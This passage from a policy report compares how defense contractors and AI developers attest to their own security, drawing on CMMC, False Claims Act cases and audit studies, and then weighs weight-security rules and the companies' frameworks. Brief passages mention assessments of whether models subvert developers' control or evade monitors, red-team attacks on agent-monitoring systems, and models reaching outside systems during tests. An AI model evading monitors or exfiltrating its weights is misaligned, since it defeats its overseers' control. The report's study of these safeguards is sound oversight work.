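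A separate Inspector General audit found that contractors doing military research were also failing to protect CUI, according to Inside Defense.

### From a promise to a score

In November 2020 the department began requiring contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and file the result in its Supplier Performance Risk System. A company starts with 110 points and generally loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is −203. Contracting officers could now see each company's score, which in most cases the company had calculated itself.

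The department designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to add outside assessors. The program took effect on 10 November 2025, more than six years after the audit, and the department planned to phase it in. SecurityWeek, an industry news site, describes three levels:

| Level | What the company handles | Self-assessment | Outside assessment in the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
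| 1 | Nonpublic information about a contract | Every year, against 15 requirements | None |
| 2 | CUI | Every three years, against 110 requirements | By an approved private firm, starting in November 2026 |
| 3 | Critical CUI that advanced attackers may target | Not sufficient | By the government, starting in November 2027 |

The department, now also called the Department of War, requires companies to affirm their compliance after each assessment and once a year, according to its *About CMMC*. A senior official responsible for the company's compliance must make the affirmation. A company that misses a yearly affirmation loses its Level 2 status. A company can pass Level 2 conditionally with some requirements unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days.

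The CMMC affirming official vouches for more than a senior management official (SMO) does, because the affirming official states that the company complies with the requirements. But the SMO has a new inspection to rely on every year. At CMMC Level 2, the affirming official can affirm compliance in the second and third years based on the first year's assessment, much as the 2016 NISPOM text would have allowed.

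### The 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended the phase in which private assessors would start checking companies for Level 2 contracts, four months before it was due to begin. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work and announced a 60-day review. Self-assessments continue, along with "select government-led assessments". *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Cohen Seglias, says a memo also told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing solicitations and contracts.

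For now, the department lets a contractor win new work involving CUI based on its own assessment, but the contractor's customers may want more. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by the compliance software company Secureframe, describes an April notice in which a unit of the defense company L3Harris told suppliers to get certified by 30 July. The department's suspension doesn't oblige such companies to drop requirements they set for their own reasons.

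The review's questions for industry included some on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the review drew more than 1,100 responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause.

But not all the responses support the department's explanation. *CMMC Pause*, a post by the security vendor Hive Systems, summarizes press reports on 997 of them. Companies often complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, and about not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned assessors' fees. Most of the other costs come from meeting requirements already in the contracts, so suspending outside assessments saves a company that money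 only if it doesn't meet them.

In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term options, including a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had not yet approved any of them or set a new date.

### What a false statement can cost

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. A contractor that bills the Army knowing it hasn't met the contract's security requirements may be making a false claim, even if every hour on the invoice is accurate.

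"Knowingly" in this law includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an executive who avoids asking questions before signing is less safe than under the criminal law on false statements.

The law also lets an employee who knows of a fraud sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret while the government investigates. If the case succeeds, the employee gets 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a firm that represents whistleblowers.

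One of those clients worked for MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that from January 2018 to February 2023 it had not fully implemented the 110 requirements. It also admitted that, for most of that period, it used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the federal baseline.

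| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | A consultant tells the company that its score is −142 |
| January 2023 | The company's head of security files a whistleblower suit |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP corrects its score |
| March 2025 | The Department of Justice announces the $4.6 million settlement |

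The gap is too large to come from a few borderline judgments. A company that scores 104 has lost six points, so it can have failed at most six requirements. At −142, it has lost 252 of a possible 313 points. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the consultant found MORSECORP failing 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of the 110.

The admitted facts don't establish whether anybody at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that the company's score of 104 was wrong. A badly trained employee might have ticked "yes" wherever a written policy existed. But the company had reason to doubt the score by July 2022 and took another 11 months to correct it. Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defense contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

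The company paid for an honest assessment but left its old score in place. The government learned of this from a whistleblower, not an inspection. Foley & Lardner (2025) identify him as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, who received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. A facility security officer whose senior management official signed a false certification would be in much the same position as Berich.

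In September 2025 a research corporation affiliated with the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000 to settle a similar case. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020 when it had no campus-wide system to score. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought the suit. The settlement included no finding of liability.

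LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, settled for $507,144 in June 2026 over two Navy contracts. Secureframe reports that government assessors had scored the company at −170, a loss of almost 90% of the available points. The announcement named no whistleblower. The government alleged that the failures had lasted from May 2021 to March 2025, so even very weak security can go unpunished for years.

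Whistleblowers and investigators choose their cases, so these three show how wrong a company's account of its security can be, but not how often that happens. Enforcement is also rare. MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Department of Justice began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and the two largest settlements were for $11 million each.

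Suppose a company can save $500,000 by ignoring some requirements and would pay $4.6 million if caught. It gains financially unless the chance of getting caught is above 11%. Nine settlements in three and a half years, among many thousands of contractors, suggest a much lower chance. The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and ruined careers, and more suits may be under way in secret. Still, the law probably deters companies most where somebody inside knows the truth and is willing to sue.

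### Health privacy audits

The security rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organizations to analyze the risks to their electronic patient records and periodically evaluate their own security. Most had to comply by April 2005. The rule doesn't require executives to sign a statement to the government, so later audits tested unsigned self-assessments. But from 2011, doctors and hospitals that wanted federal bonuses for using electronic records had to attest that they had carried out or reviewed a risk analysis.

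The health department's Office for Civil Rights audited 115 organizations in a pilot in 2011 and 2012, and only 13 had no findings. The office's *2016–2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes a second round of audits, which covered 166 health care organizations and 41 of their contractors and tested different groups on different rules. Only 14% of the health care organizations tested on risk analysis, and 17% of the contractors, had substantially done what the rule required.

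These audits were mostly remote reviews of documents the organizations uploaded, so some organizations may have failed because of poor paperwork rather than poor security. But a risk analysis is itself a form of self-assessment. The main problem was that more than ten years after the deadline, most of the organizations couldn't show that they had properly assessed themselves at all, not that auditors disagreed with their conclusions. DCSA's reviewers describe the same fault when they complain of missing or "pencil whipped" self-inspections.

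The audits did not lead to regular outside checks. In 2024 the health department's Inspector General reported that the second round had covered only 8 of 180 requirements, and recommended that the office make sure organizations correct the deficiencies it finds. In January 2025 the department proposed more detailed rules that would still rely largely on self-assessment. Organizations would audit their own compliance every year, and their contractors would certify their technical safeguards in writing.

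### Executives, auditors and financial controls

The best evidence on whether an outside check makes a signed statement more accurate comes from accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other large companies, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. They must also certify that they have evaluated the controls meant to keep errors out of the accounts. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison, a far more specific penalty than any in the NISPOM.

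Management must also publish its own assessment of these controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must give a separate opinion on the controls. Smaller companies need only the self-assessment, not the auditor's opinion, so researchers can study what happens without the auditor.

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, which means the controls must have been weak when the original accounts were published. Only about a third of these companies had reported a weakness at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. Larger companies needed an auditor's opinion on their controls during this period, so in many cases the auditors must also have missed the weaknesses or accepted the company's judgment. Companies that needed to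 raise outside money were less likely to report a weakness, which suggests that incentives matter as well as competence.

The study covers only companies whose weak controls led to an error that somebody later found. It leaves out weak controls that did no visible damage and companies that found and fixed a weakness early, so the true reporting rate could be higher or lower than a third.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on their internal controls saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies reported sound controls when they probably had weak ones, and then didn't fix them. The paper estimates that this reduced their earnings by $719 million. It also estimates that their market value would have fallen by $935 million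 sooner if they had disclosed the weaknesses.

Adding the last two figures together would be a mistake, because when a share price falls late, the people who bought too early lose money but the people who sold to them gain. The loss of earnings is the fairer figure to compare with the fees, and it is still almost twice as large. But nobody audited the exempt companies' controls, so the researchers had to infer which companies had misreported, and a different method might give a different total.

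Bedard and Graham (2011) help explain why an auditor makes a difference. They used records from several large audit firms to see who had found each weakness. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses that remained uncorrected, and companies tended to rate their own weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. The first finding somewhat understates how much the companies detected, because it leaves out weaknesses they found and fixed in time. The difference in severity ratings is harder to discount. An FSO deciding whether an incident was a possible compromise makes the same kind of judgment and has the same reason to choose the milder answer.

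### The secure-software form

The federal government has also tried signed statements from its software suppliers. President Biden ordered new rules in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into government networks through an update to SolarWinds, a widely used network management program. The cybersecurity agency CISA released the resulting form in March 2024. A software producer's chief executive or a designated employee signed it to attest that the company followed certain secure development practices. Agencies were to collect the forms, but a company could submit an approved outside assessor's report instead.

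In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered a plan to check the statements. Companies would have had to send evidence with their forms, CISA would have verified a selection, and the government would have encouraged referring statements that failed verification to the Attorney General. President Trump struck out those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement that agencies collect the forms, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still ask for the forms.

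The government doesn't seem to have published any comparison between the forms and what outsiders found at the same companies. Calling the forms "unproven" was therefore fair, but the government had dropped the checks that might have shown whether they were useful. The form's withdrawal is weak evidence about whether executives signed it truthfully.

### What self-assessment does well

Self-assessment is cheaper. Secureframe cites Small Business Administration estimates that Level 2 costs about $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The difference of roughly $205,000 could decide whether a company with 20 employees bids for defense work, but a company that assesses itself would still pay almost two-thirds of the higher figure.

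Self-assessment can also cover every contractor at once. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, quotes experts who say the program needs thousands of assessors and has about 100. The department says CMMC affects more than 120,000 small businesses. If only 30,000 of them needed an outside assessment every three years, 100 assessment firms would each have to complete 100 assessments a year. By the end of March 2026, companies held a total of 1,074 Level 2 certifications. Requiring outside assessments immediately would have left most contractors waiting, with nobody checking their security in the meantime.

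A company can also inspect itself more often than an outsider can. A yearly self-inspection could find a new fault after six months on average, compared with 18 months for an assessor who comes every three years. SC Media reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has criticized CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. More frequent inspection helps only if the company does it properly. MORSECORP found out about its problems eight months before the subpoena because it had hired somebody competent to look. That counts as self-assessment in the broad sense, and it worked, but the company's reporting failed.

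The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors, argues that self-attestation has already been tried in the defense industry and has failed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessments, and its argument combines two claims. The evidence is strong that a company's statement is poor proof of its security when nobody is likely to check it. The evidence is much weaker that companies would be just as insecure if they didn't have to assess themselves, because none of these audits and studies compared companies that assess themselves with similar companies that don't. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven US compliance regimes and likewise found more gaps where verification, enforcement or another basic element was weak.

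Meanwhile, self-attestation is spreading. In June 2026 the government proposed to extend CUI protection requirements to nearly all federal contractors, including civilian ones. The proposal relies on the companies' own statements, which contracting staff would validate as part of normal contract management, and includes no outside assessments.

The Department of Defense could find out fairly cheaply how far to trust such statements, because it already has assessors who score companies against the 110 requirements and has the companies' own scores on file. If it assessed 100 companies at random and found that 10 had overstated their scores by more than 50 points, it could estimate that about 10% of all companies had done so, give or take six percentage points.

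## What AI developers now state about their own security, and who checks it

AI developers publish a fair amount about their security, but outsiders can verify very little of it. Defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) at least score themselves against a common list of 110 requirements. AI developers mostly choose their own standard, and no US law requires an inspector to check whether they meet it.

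### Why stolen weights matter

Most leading developers keep their weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet. This lets them refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without these controls and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't get the copy back.

Model weights are slightly harder to steal because the file is large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send that out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic, though a limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out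 on a drive.

The usual standard for weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, from the research institute RAND. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The budgets are roughly what such an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
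| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack. They range from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, so a company could be at SL4 against one attack and SL1 against another, and its real level is that of its weakest defense.

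A security level is also harder to confirm than compliance with a NISPOM rule, because "SL3" is a prediction about what would happen if a criminal group tried to break in. An assessor could work from the measures RAND's report lists for each level and the first version of requirements for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. But nobody publicly states developers' current levels, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, had to estimate them.

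A model's weights and the methods behind it are both worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods, which a thief can sometimes learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

### What the law requires developers to say

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with large models and more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework on their websites. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so it has to cover employees as well as hackers. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but can't download.

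The company must update the framework at least once a year, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. This resembles the contractor's yearly cycle, except that the company doesn't have to inspect its practices before updating its description of them. The company must also describe its internal governance, but the law doesn't require an executive to sign anything or an outsider to check the company's security.

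SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than a quarter of what MORSECORP paid over its cybersecurity failures. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an executive who believed a wrong report from the security team would probably be safe, as with the SMO's certification.

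The law's incident rule requires a developer to tell the state about a theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report the theft under that rule. By contrast, a cleared defense contractor must promptly report even a suspected loss of a classified document.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their cybersecurity practices and to report incidents within 72 hours. Companies can redact their reports on new models for security reasons, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original information for five years. An investigator could therefore check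 the redacted information later.

The New York Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and head of information security. It therefore has more experience with signed certifications than most regulators that might oversee AI developers.

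Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, instead of only describing what they do. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives the details. Each signatory defines a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, adopts measures to meet it, and reports on them to the EU's AI Office. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

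| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must describe | How they secure unreleased weights | Their cybersecurity practices | The attackers they intend to stop, and their defenses |
| Main audience | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Executive's signature on the security statement | Not required | Not required by the act | Not required |
| Outside check of security | Not required | Not required by the act | Reviews where necessary, under the code |
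| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

A developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover would risk fines of up to $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. But the EU receives the most detailed information in private, so the public has to trust the AI Office to notice a false statement.

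President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

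The order sets cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions for the government's access to the models, but it has no provision for developers to meet or report on any standard for securing their own weights. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft. The section on these models includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

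### What the companies promise

The scope of Anthropic's security promises depends on its definitions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company commits to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, according to its online list of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic made the change eight days before it first activated the standard.

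Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 did address insiders. They included an insider threat program, temporary access to weights that a second employee must approve, and fake weights to lure intruders. A company can have all of these and still doubt that they would stop a clever engineer, and it is better to admit that doubt than to claim otherwise. But a reader who saw only "ASL-3" would probably assume more protection than the company promises.

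The policy also recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the whole industry and says it can't commit to it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a company that meets strict requirements while its rivals don't might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety.

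That argument is stronger for pausing development than for security. A company that pauses can't stop its rivals from building the same model, but if it secures the world's best model, a thief has to settle for a weaker one, whatever the rivals do. The argument still has some force for security, because strict security slows research and costs money. It is weakest for a company with a clear lead, whose weights are most worth stealing.

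OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, and later versions may differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Its own ASL-3, with SL4 as an industry goal | Its own "High" and "Critical" standards | Levels based on RAND's, from SL2 to SL4 depending on the model's abilities |
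| Who oversees it | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with an outside trust that has some powers over reviews | A safety advisory group, with final decisions by company leaders and oversight by a board committee | Internal safety councils |
| Outside security tests | Planned penetration tests by outside experts | Lists regular audits by outsiders among its controls | None promised in the framework |

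Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, so its intentions are the easiest to compare with other companies', but recommending a level is not the same as stating that the company has reached it. None of the three frameworks requires an executive to certify each year that someone inspected the controls protecting model weights and that the company fixed any faults. Even a one-person cleared defense contractor signs this kind of certification for its own security controls.

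All three companies also have certifications from outside auditors for at least some of their services, such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The audits are mainly meant to reassure business customers about their data, and an auditor can confirm that a company follows a sound process without testing whether a state agency could steal a model. No detailed report from an outside penetration test of any of the three companies' weight storage seems to be public.

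Anthropic does publish some evidence of its own. Its February 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security with an overview and a list of notable controls. The appendix takes up about two of the report's more than 100 pages, and the company entirely redacted the appendix before it. Its August report also has a weight security appendix. Some brevity makes sense, since a full public description of the defenses would help attackers. That risk is a reason to show the details to a trusted outsider instead, as contractors do when they keep their self-inspection reports for DCSA's reviewers.

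### Taking one promise apart

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". The company says these include filters that block dangerous requests and "a number of noteworthy security controls", and a reader can check some of this.

| Part of the promise | What a reader can verify | What a reader can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| "ASL-3" | What the standard covers, and which insiders it leaves out | Whether the company meets it |
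| "Maintain or improve" | Changes to the policy's wording | Changes to the defenses |
| Filters | Whether the public version of a model refuses dangerous requests | Whether the filters work for staff and contractors |
| "Security controls" | The descriptions in Anthropic's plans and reports | Whether the controls work, and whether they cover every copy of the weights |

An outside inspector with access to the company could check much of the last column quickly. For example, the inspector could ask an employee to try to open the weights without a second person's approval, then compare the list of approvals with the storage system's log. If the log showed 40 sessions and the company had only 37 approvals on file, at least three sessions would have had no recorded approval. The facility security officer at the engineering company compared check sheets with the alarm log in the same way.

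### Assessors inside the companies

Such outsiders now exist, but their announced work is mostly about how the models behave. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compares them to the resident examiners that bank regulators place in the largest banks.

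Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information could help rival developers, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

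Readers of such a report have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting Anthropic alone. METR (2026) had already reviewed the part of the February risk report on whether a model could automate research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An outsider who read the appendix on weight security as closely might well find similar mistakes.

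OpenAI made narrower agreements in November, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
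| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve its embedded staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

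OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

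Mowshowitz also quotes an unusual condition that Apollo disclosed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The condition prevents Apollo from publishing employees' unverified remarks as fact, but it also means that some of its findings could rest on OpenAI's own attestations, even though an outside assessor is supposed to check the company's claims.

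None of the four agreements names weight security as a subject. Apollo and METR will look at whether models evade controls, which might include trying to copy their own weights, but they haven't said they will test whether a person could steal the weights. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It lets METR report on the company's risks, incidents and practices, so METR could probably look into weight security. METR hasn't announced plans to do so, and its published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report cover misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend) and automated research. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work on models, alignment and safeguards, and doesn't mention weights either.

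The closest things to outside security tests are two exercises reported in METR's *Updates*. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring its AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organization. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This suggests that a competent outsider can find weaknesses in a few weeks that the company's own staff have missed, although neither exercise tested how the company stores its model weights.

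Assessors with deep access also create a security risk, because each one is another insider. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have good reason to vet assessors, just as the government requires a contractor's outside inspectors to hold clearances. But a company that vets its own assessors can also reject those it expects to be difficult.

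### When statements and practice differ

The public cases are too few to show how often developers' statements about security are wrong. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a gap in the filters it had promised, which the company had failed to notice for eleven months. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A customer who tested the public model during that time could have found the filters working perfectly.

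Anthropic found and published this fault itself, so the case also supports self-assessment. But the company took almost a year to notice that a safeguard was off. Missing controls on model weights could be even harder to notice, because they have no visible effect until someone steals the weights. An outside trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web said the trust had not requested one for this report.

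In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organizations' computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the incidents to a mistake in the setup of an outside firm's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security", according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Nobody stole any model weights, but Anthropic had believed the test environment was cut off from the internet, and nobody had checked.

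Older incidents are closer to theft. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

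Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a US office while he was in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He didn't take weights either, but a company that wants to claim SL3 has to plan for insiders like him.

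In early 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked. Someone posted them online within about a week of Meta giving approved researchers access. The leak shows how quickly a developer can lose control of weights once a single recipient breaks the rules. It is weak evidence of how well Meta guards weights it keeps to itself, because Meta had chosen to share these with many people.

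No leading US developer seems to have announced a theft of its private weights. This is weak evidence of good security, because a careful thief would leave the original files in place and the developer might not notice. If it did notice, California's incident rule wouldn't require it to report the theft unless somebody was hurt.

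## Which parts of the contractor model would work for AI developers

An AI developer could adopt about half of the contractor model on its own. It could name a senior official, inspect the security of its model weights every year and keep a written report. The other half mostly depends on the government, which would have to agree on a standard, send inspectors, screen staff and have something it could withdraw from a company that fails.

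| Part of the model | What a cleared contractor faces | What an AI developer faces | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed common standard | The NISPOM | Its own framework | An agreed list of controls for weights, and tests against strong attackers |
| Named official | An SMO who can't delegate accountability | No duty for an executive to certify weight security | A board resolution, or a law to make it binding |
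| Yearly inspection of the whole program | A legal duty, which includes the insider threat program | In California, a yearly update of the framework, but no inspection | A duty to inspect every place that holds weights |
| Report for inspectors | The company keeps it until after DCSA's next review | Short public reports, some with redactions | A duty to keep the full report, and somebody with a right to read it |
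| Government reviewer with a right of entry | DCSA, which can arrive unannounced | Assessors whom the company invites | A statute, and inspectors who understand AI systems |
| Vetted staff | Government clearances | Whatever checks the employer chooses | Legal authority for government screening |
| Privilege that the government can withdraw | The facility clearance | No license that depends on weight security | A license, or a condition on government purchases |

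### What a company could do on its own

The requirement that a named senior official certify the inspection is the easiest part to copy. If the chief executive signs, the head of security doesn't have to vouch for a budget that somebody else controls. But the chief executive also decides how fast to release new models, which is a strong commercial reason to accept a weak inspection. Many SMOs have the same conflict, which is one reason DCSA visits contractors.

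The inspection has to cover the whole company, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy of the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an examiner can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A developer might protect its public service well but leave its weight storage exposed. It may also have research versions of a model that few people know about, or custom weights in a customer's data center. The inspection should therefore start with an inventory of every copy of the weights, like a contractor's yearly inventory of Top Secret documents.

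A frank internal report is more useful than a published one that lawyers have softened, but only if an outsider can eventually read it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, suggests that developers file unredacted versions of their public safety reports with a regulator. The regulator could then check what the company left out. The same arrangement would work for security reports, but a regulator that stores descriptions of several companies' weaknesses becomes a target itself. Inspectors could avoid this by reading the reports at the company, as DCSA's inspectors do.

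### A standard to inspect against

The NISPOM mostly sets out what contractors must do. A security manager interviewed for Mitch and colleagues' 2025 RAND report on governing AI security said this clarity made the rules easier to follow. Other interviewees found detailed rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure.

RAND's security levels, by contrast, describe which attackers a company should be able to stop. A workable standard probably needs both this kind of rule and rules that require specific measures, and Mitch and colleagues combine the two in one of their proposals. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether two people approve each session that accesses the model weights. No inspector can confirm a company's claim that it would stop a foreign intelligence agency, but a test team can disprove the claim by breaking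 in.

Someone also has to keep the standard current. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a regulator set AI safety standards and never let them fall below a level already reached. Applied to security, this would rule out changes like Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard covers. But the "level" should mean the protection achieved, because a rule that preserved specific controls would make companies keep obsolete ones.

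### Who owns the secrets

The government owns most of the secrets that contractors hold and can demand them back if a company breaks the rules. AI developers create and own their model weights, so the government has nothing to reclaim.

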